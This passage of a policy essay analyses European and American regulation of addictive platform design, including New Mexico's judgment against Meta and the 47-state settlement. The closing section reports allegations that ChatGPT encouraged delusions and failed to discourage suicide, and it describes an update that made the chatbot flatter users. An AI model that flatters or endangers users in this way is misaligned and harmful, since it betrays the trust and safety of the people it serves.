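She also criticises the proposal's treatment of vulnerability, arguing that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make anyone easier to influence. The proposal recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which Sibony and her co-authors welcome, but it covers only circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Someone who keeps scrolling at midnight because she is tired would probably not qualify.

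Other consumer-law scholars had asked for outright bans before the Commission published its text. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and that companies have far more power and information than their users. The full version, published by the DSA Observatory (2026), calls for adding some addictive practices to the blacklist. An off switch protects the people who use it, but the company still earns more from users who leave the addictive features on.

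ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category of addictive design. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and says the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

A feature can keep people online longer than they want without making anyone ill, so the clinical objection doesn't defeat the rule. But the word "excessive" needs a standard. The best one available is probably how long users say they meant to stay. A company could ask them and compare their answers with its logs. A novel that keeps someone up late would sometimes fail the same test, but online services can also send users notifications the next day, which a novel's publisher can't do.

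The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposals would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimated continuing cost to businesses is €678 million a year, about a twentieth of that. Both figures cover many measures, so they don't show whether an off switch is better than a default-off rule. By counting lost time, the Commission accepts that people can lose something by using a free service.

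### Control, information and consent

Control, as defined earlier, requires a target, observation and adjustment, and European rules interfere with different parts of this process.

| Rule | What it can change |
|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25; Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Adjustments that deceive people or distort their decisions |
| DSA, Article 27 | None of the parts, though users can learn how the ranking works |
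| DSA, Article 38 | The use of personal data in ranking, for users who choose the plain feed |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Any part that creates a serious risk |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or exploitative adjustments that cause significant harm |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Certain adjustments, for users who turn them off |

Article 27 and most uses of Article 25 address problems with information or consent. They are based on the assumption that users who know the facts and have a fair choice can protect themselves. The AI Act also focuses on people's ability to make an informed decision, although its rule on exploiting vulnerable people can apply even when a company hides nothing.

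Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) come closest to treating design as a form of control. They let the Commission examine how a whole service affects its users over time, regardless of what they agreed to, and demand changes to what its recommender system prioritises. The cases against TikTok and Meta will test the limits of these powers.

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act combines the two approaches. It addresses a concern about control, that streaks and autoplay can keep people on a service even when they know exactly what is happening. But its remedy is a choice in a settings menu, which the people most affected may be the least likely to make. A company could also keep viewing time as its target and look for a replacement feature that Article 17 does not yet cover.

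## How do American courts and legislatures treat platform design?

American officials have less room to order design changes than the European Commission, which can make a large platform change a design that creates a serious risk. The First Amendment limits how far governments can regulate speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Whether these protections apply to a feed depends largely on whether it is a product or a selection of other people's speech. The maker of a product, such as a car, may have to pay when a bad design injures someone, but the law mostly lets editors decide what to select, as they do for a newspaper's letters page.

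### Product or speech?

A company can invoke Section 230 if it runs an online service and the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. People who sue over design argue that the company broke the ordinary duty to make a reasonably safe product, and that this claim has nothing to do with publishing.

This argument worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) for the parents of two young men who died in a car crash. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and someone in the car had opened the app to record theirs, which was over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the parents sue because Snap had made the filter itself and the danger did not come from another user's post. A feed is a harder case because its purpose is to show people posts.

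In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, had challenged both laws. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices, much as an editor does, when it selects and orders posts according to its own content rules. But the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It expressly left open the status of feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the algorithms behind such feeds might get less First Amendment protection.

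Like most large feeds, X removes posts that break its rules, such as spam and violent posts, then ranks the rest mostly by predicted user reactions. X could argue that the weights in its ranking formula are editorial judgements. An opponent could answer that giving extra weight to users copying a post's link doesn't reflect X's opinion of which posts are worth reading.

The companies' two defences can also conflict. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "blackout challenge" video. A federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, as *Moody* implied, Section 230 does not apply, because it covers only content provided by others. Another appeals court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. A company that calls its ranking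 speech may therefore strengthen its First Amendment defence but lose its Section 230 defence, depending on where it is sued.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard a test case from a large group of similar lawsuits. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom court documents call K.G.M., said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube as defendants.

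On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent (KFI AM 640, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case*, 2026). The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Daily Journal, *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*, 2026). In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

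On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial. She concluded that Section 230 does not address design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). The Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she also rejected a First Amendment defence. Both companies still planned to appeal, according to *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026) on OpenClassActions, a website that tracks lawsuits.

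The verdict shows that a jury can accept the design argument, but designers can learn little from it about what to change. In its *Verdict Form* (2026), the Los Angeles Superior Court asked jurors whether YouTube had been negligent in its "design or operation", and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. A juror could answer yes to both questions because of autoplay, recommendations or the two together. The jury also had to decide only one woman's case, so its finding does not establish how common such harm is.

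### New Mexico and the polluting factory

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children in the state. The New Mexico Department of Justice later said it had deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher and had targeted how the company designed and maintained its products.

The case had two trials. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a trial without a jury to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air.

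Biedscheid decided that they were. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in Santa Fe on 6 August, ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's penalty. The money goes into a fund to reduce the harm, with $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening, although PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) called it a fine. The state had asked for a 15-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared responsibility.

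Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court can make a factory stop polluting but should not demolish it or interfere with what it makes. Judge Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

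Much of the evidence about Meta's aims came from its internal documents. A 2020 presentation had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another to "Less Time Spent". A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". These documents help show that Meta had a target for people's behaviour and watched how they responded.

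The evidence that the platforms caused a mental health crisis is more open to dispute. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils and published research to estimate how many problems social media had caused. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not otherwise have had, and that these children made up 21 per cent of those with such a concern. If both figures are right, nearly half of all children that age had a concern, so the category must be broad. A survey taken at one time also cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Ward adjusted for other factors, but his estimates covered social media in general, not Meta's apps or any single feature.

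Three of Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes these harms. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive. He preferred to weigh the surveys together with experiments, internal documents and the testimony of doctors and teachers, which is a reasonable way to decide a civil case. However, this evidence supports a claim about a whole state less strongly than it supports the claim that some children were badly hurt.

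### Why the feed stayed the same

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications made the apps very hard for many teenagers to stop using. He quoted a 2026 advisory in which the Surgeon General urged companies to eliminate autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms, but he did not order changes to any of the three.

His first reason was that Meta was the only company in court, so restricting features that its competitors also used could have damaged its business and sent teenagers elsewhere. His second was that the three features directly affect how people see posts, so an order to change them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He considered notifications and like counts less closely connected to content and restricted both for users under 18. He also limited those users to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

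This result is awkward because Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from a claim about its features, then cited it as a reason not to order changes to the most important ones. Under his order, Meta must help pay to treat the harm but can keep much of the design that he found contributed to it.

The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day. It would affect the heaviest users, since the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform, or about 145 hours a month. But a teenager could still use the apps for nine hours a day for the first ten days of each month.

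The limits apply only in New Mexico, and PBS News reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing them. Meta told Source NM that it would appeal, and the attorney general expected the appeal to take "months, if not years". The order pauses the five-year period during any appeal if Meta posts a bond guaranteeing payment.

### The settlement with 47 states

Twenty-nine other states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and more brought their own cases. They alleged that Meta had designed features that encouraged compulsive use, had misled the public about the risks, and had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The first trial, involving four of the states, began in Oakland, California,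 on 18 August.

Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. If the full amount were paid in ten equal yearly instalments, each would be less than 1 per cent of that revenue.

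*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the design changes. The table compares them with Biedscheid's order. The changes and the order both apply to Facebook and Instagram users under 18.

| Feature | New Mexico order | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
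| Access at night | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, except messages from contacts and urgent alerts | Blocked by default during the same hours |
| Like counts | Hidden, unless a parent agrees to show them | Hidden |
| Ranking | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed without personalisation |
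| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change | No change announced |

Meta also agreed to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, improve its checks on users' ages and answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will oversee compliance.

The two-hour limit should work better than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, because only a parent can lift it. Its effect will depend on how many parents lift it and how many teenagers claim to be adults. The settlement also partly solves the competition problem that worried Biedscheid. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

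Announcements that day described the settlement as awaiting court approval, but WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that her judgment gave Meta six months to change its products, which puts the deadline in late February 2027. Florida, Texas and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

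A settlement can go further than a contested order because a company can agree to restrictions that a court might not have the power to impose. Because the terms are agreed, a settlement also doesn't decide whether a feed is a product or speech. The European Commission has asked Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, which the American settlement seems to leave in place.

### Does design liability punish editorial choice?

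Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thinks these cases threaten every website that carries other people's posts. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would get hooked, he argues, so the features do harm only through the content they deliver, and a lawsuit about design is really about content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who finds the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory".

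The thought experiment shows that people need something worth watching, but it does not show that design has no effect. Suppose a girl watches videos for 40 minutes when she has to start each one herself, and for 60 minutes when the same videos play automatically in the same order. She would not have watched paint dry under either design, but autoplay accounts for the extra 20 minutes. A company could measure that difference with an A/B test.

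Masnick's argument is much stronger against claims about ranking. A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts people see, so changing the algorithm changes the posts. Biedscheid put autoplay in the same category, but turning off autoplay need not change which video comes next, only whether the viewer has to choose to start it. Courts could therefore treat autoplay more like notifications without deciding whether ranking is speech.

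Masnick also worries about small websites. Every forum has to sort its posts, even if it just puts the newest first, and someone could blame the sorting for harm. A small forum would probably win such a case, since the plaintiff would have to prove that it was negligent and that the negligence caused an injury. But Section 230 is valuable to small sites largely because it ends weak cases early, before the legal bills become ruinous. A rule limited to specified features on very large platforms would reduce that risk, and European law already limits some of its duties to very large platforms.

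He also objects to the science. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious harm to their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. Her view is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims about a generation, including some of the evidence in New Mexico. It matters less to the Los Angeles verdict, which concerned one woman who said she belonged to the small group.

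Nesi also argues that reserving the word "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, so her view supports Masnick's conclusion less fully than he suggests. Most of the legal claims do not require a diagnosis. Biedscheid's findings about hard-to-resist features did not depend on whether people called the result "addiction" or "problematic use".

### State laws on addictive feeds

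Legislatures can write rules for a whole industry, which avoids the unfairness of restricting one company. California did so in 2024 with SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that recommends posts using information about the user. New York passed a similar law the same year, the SAFE for Kids Act, and its attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025.

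NetChoice, a trade association, challenged the California law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of it stand, including the restriction on feeds. The judges thought that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on how that algorithm works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

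The Ninth Circuit blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it considered the rule a restriction on content. Less than a year later, Judge Biedscheid in New Mexico imposed almost the same requirement on Meta, reasoning that like counts are among the features least connected with content. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind New Mexico's courts, but the disagreement gives Meta an obvious argument on appeal.

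A district judge had also blocked California's limits on notifications at night and during school hours, partly because apps outside the law could still interrupt children. A law that covers only social media may do too little to justify restricting speech, but extending it to every app may restrict more speech than necessary.

Rulings elsewhere have varied. In 2024 a federal judge blocked a Utah law that would have turned off autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications for minors. He concluded that the law singled out social interaction as a type of content and so had to pass the strictest constitutional test. Florida's law keeps children under 14 off certain platforms, which it defines partly by features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In November 2025 another federal appeals court let Florida enforce the law while the case continued, reasoning that it probably did not depend on content.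 Whether a court blocks such a law can therefore depend as much on how the law defines platforms as on what it requires of them.

### Could a law require friction?

Frischmann and Benesch think governments have a better option in rules about the time, place and manner of speech, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. American courts have long allowed these rules. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld New York City's requirement that performers at a bandshell in Central Park use the city's sound equipment and technician. Time, place and manner rules must apply regardless of what people say, serve a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and leave people other good ways to communicate.

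Frischmann and Benesch argue that friction required by law can meet these conditions. Suppose a state required messaging apps to impose a ten-second delay before anyone forwarded a message to more than 100 people. The delay would apply regardless of content, to a recipe as much as to a political rumour, and the sender could still forward the message or write to each person separately.

The argument works for some kinds of friction but not others. WhatsApp's forwarding limit depends on how often a message has already been forwarded, so a law requiring a similar limit could apply regardless of what the message said. Twitter's prompt to reconsider offensive replies depended on the words in the reply. Twitter was free to use that prompt, but a state that required it would be regulating speech by its content and would probably lose in court.

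The state would also need evidence that less restrictive measures would not be enough. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried measures that restricted less speech, even though the law applied regardless of what speakers said. A legislature that wanted a ten-second delay would be wise to test whether five seconds, or a warning people could dismiss, worked almost as well.

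Platforms could respond that under *Moody*, decided a year after Frischmann and Benesch's article, the layout of a feed is part of their own expression. This argument is stronger against a rule about which posts appear than against a rule requiring a pause before a user forwards one. Requiring friction in contracts raises even fewer speech problems, because governments have long regulated how people make binding agreements.

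The text of *Re-Engineering Humanity* appeared on New York City's rule-making website in April 2026. City agencies use the site to publish rules and collect public comments, so the posting does not show that any agency adopted the book's proposals.

### From feeds to chatbots

State attorneys general have begun to bring similar claims against the makers of chatbots. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court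 has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Section 230 is likely to protect OpenAI less than it protects Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own replies and OpenAI would struggle to argue that someone else provided them. Masnick's point about paint drying is also weaker for chatbots, because the same company is responsible for both the design and the content.

The First Amendment could matter more. A mother sued Character.AI because her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let claims about the app's design proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

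A claim about design would require the states to show what OpenAI should have built instead. They might point to the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a behaviour OpenAI attributed partly to training on users' approval. But the same answer may comfort one person and feed another's delusion, and a chatbot that refused every difficult conversation would fail people who needed help. Deception may be easier to prove, because the states could compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew from its own tests. New Mexico won its $375 million penalty against Meta on a similar claim.
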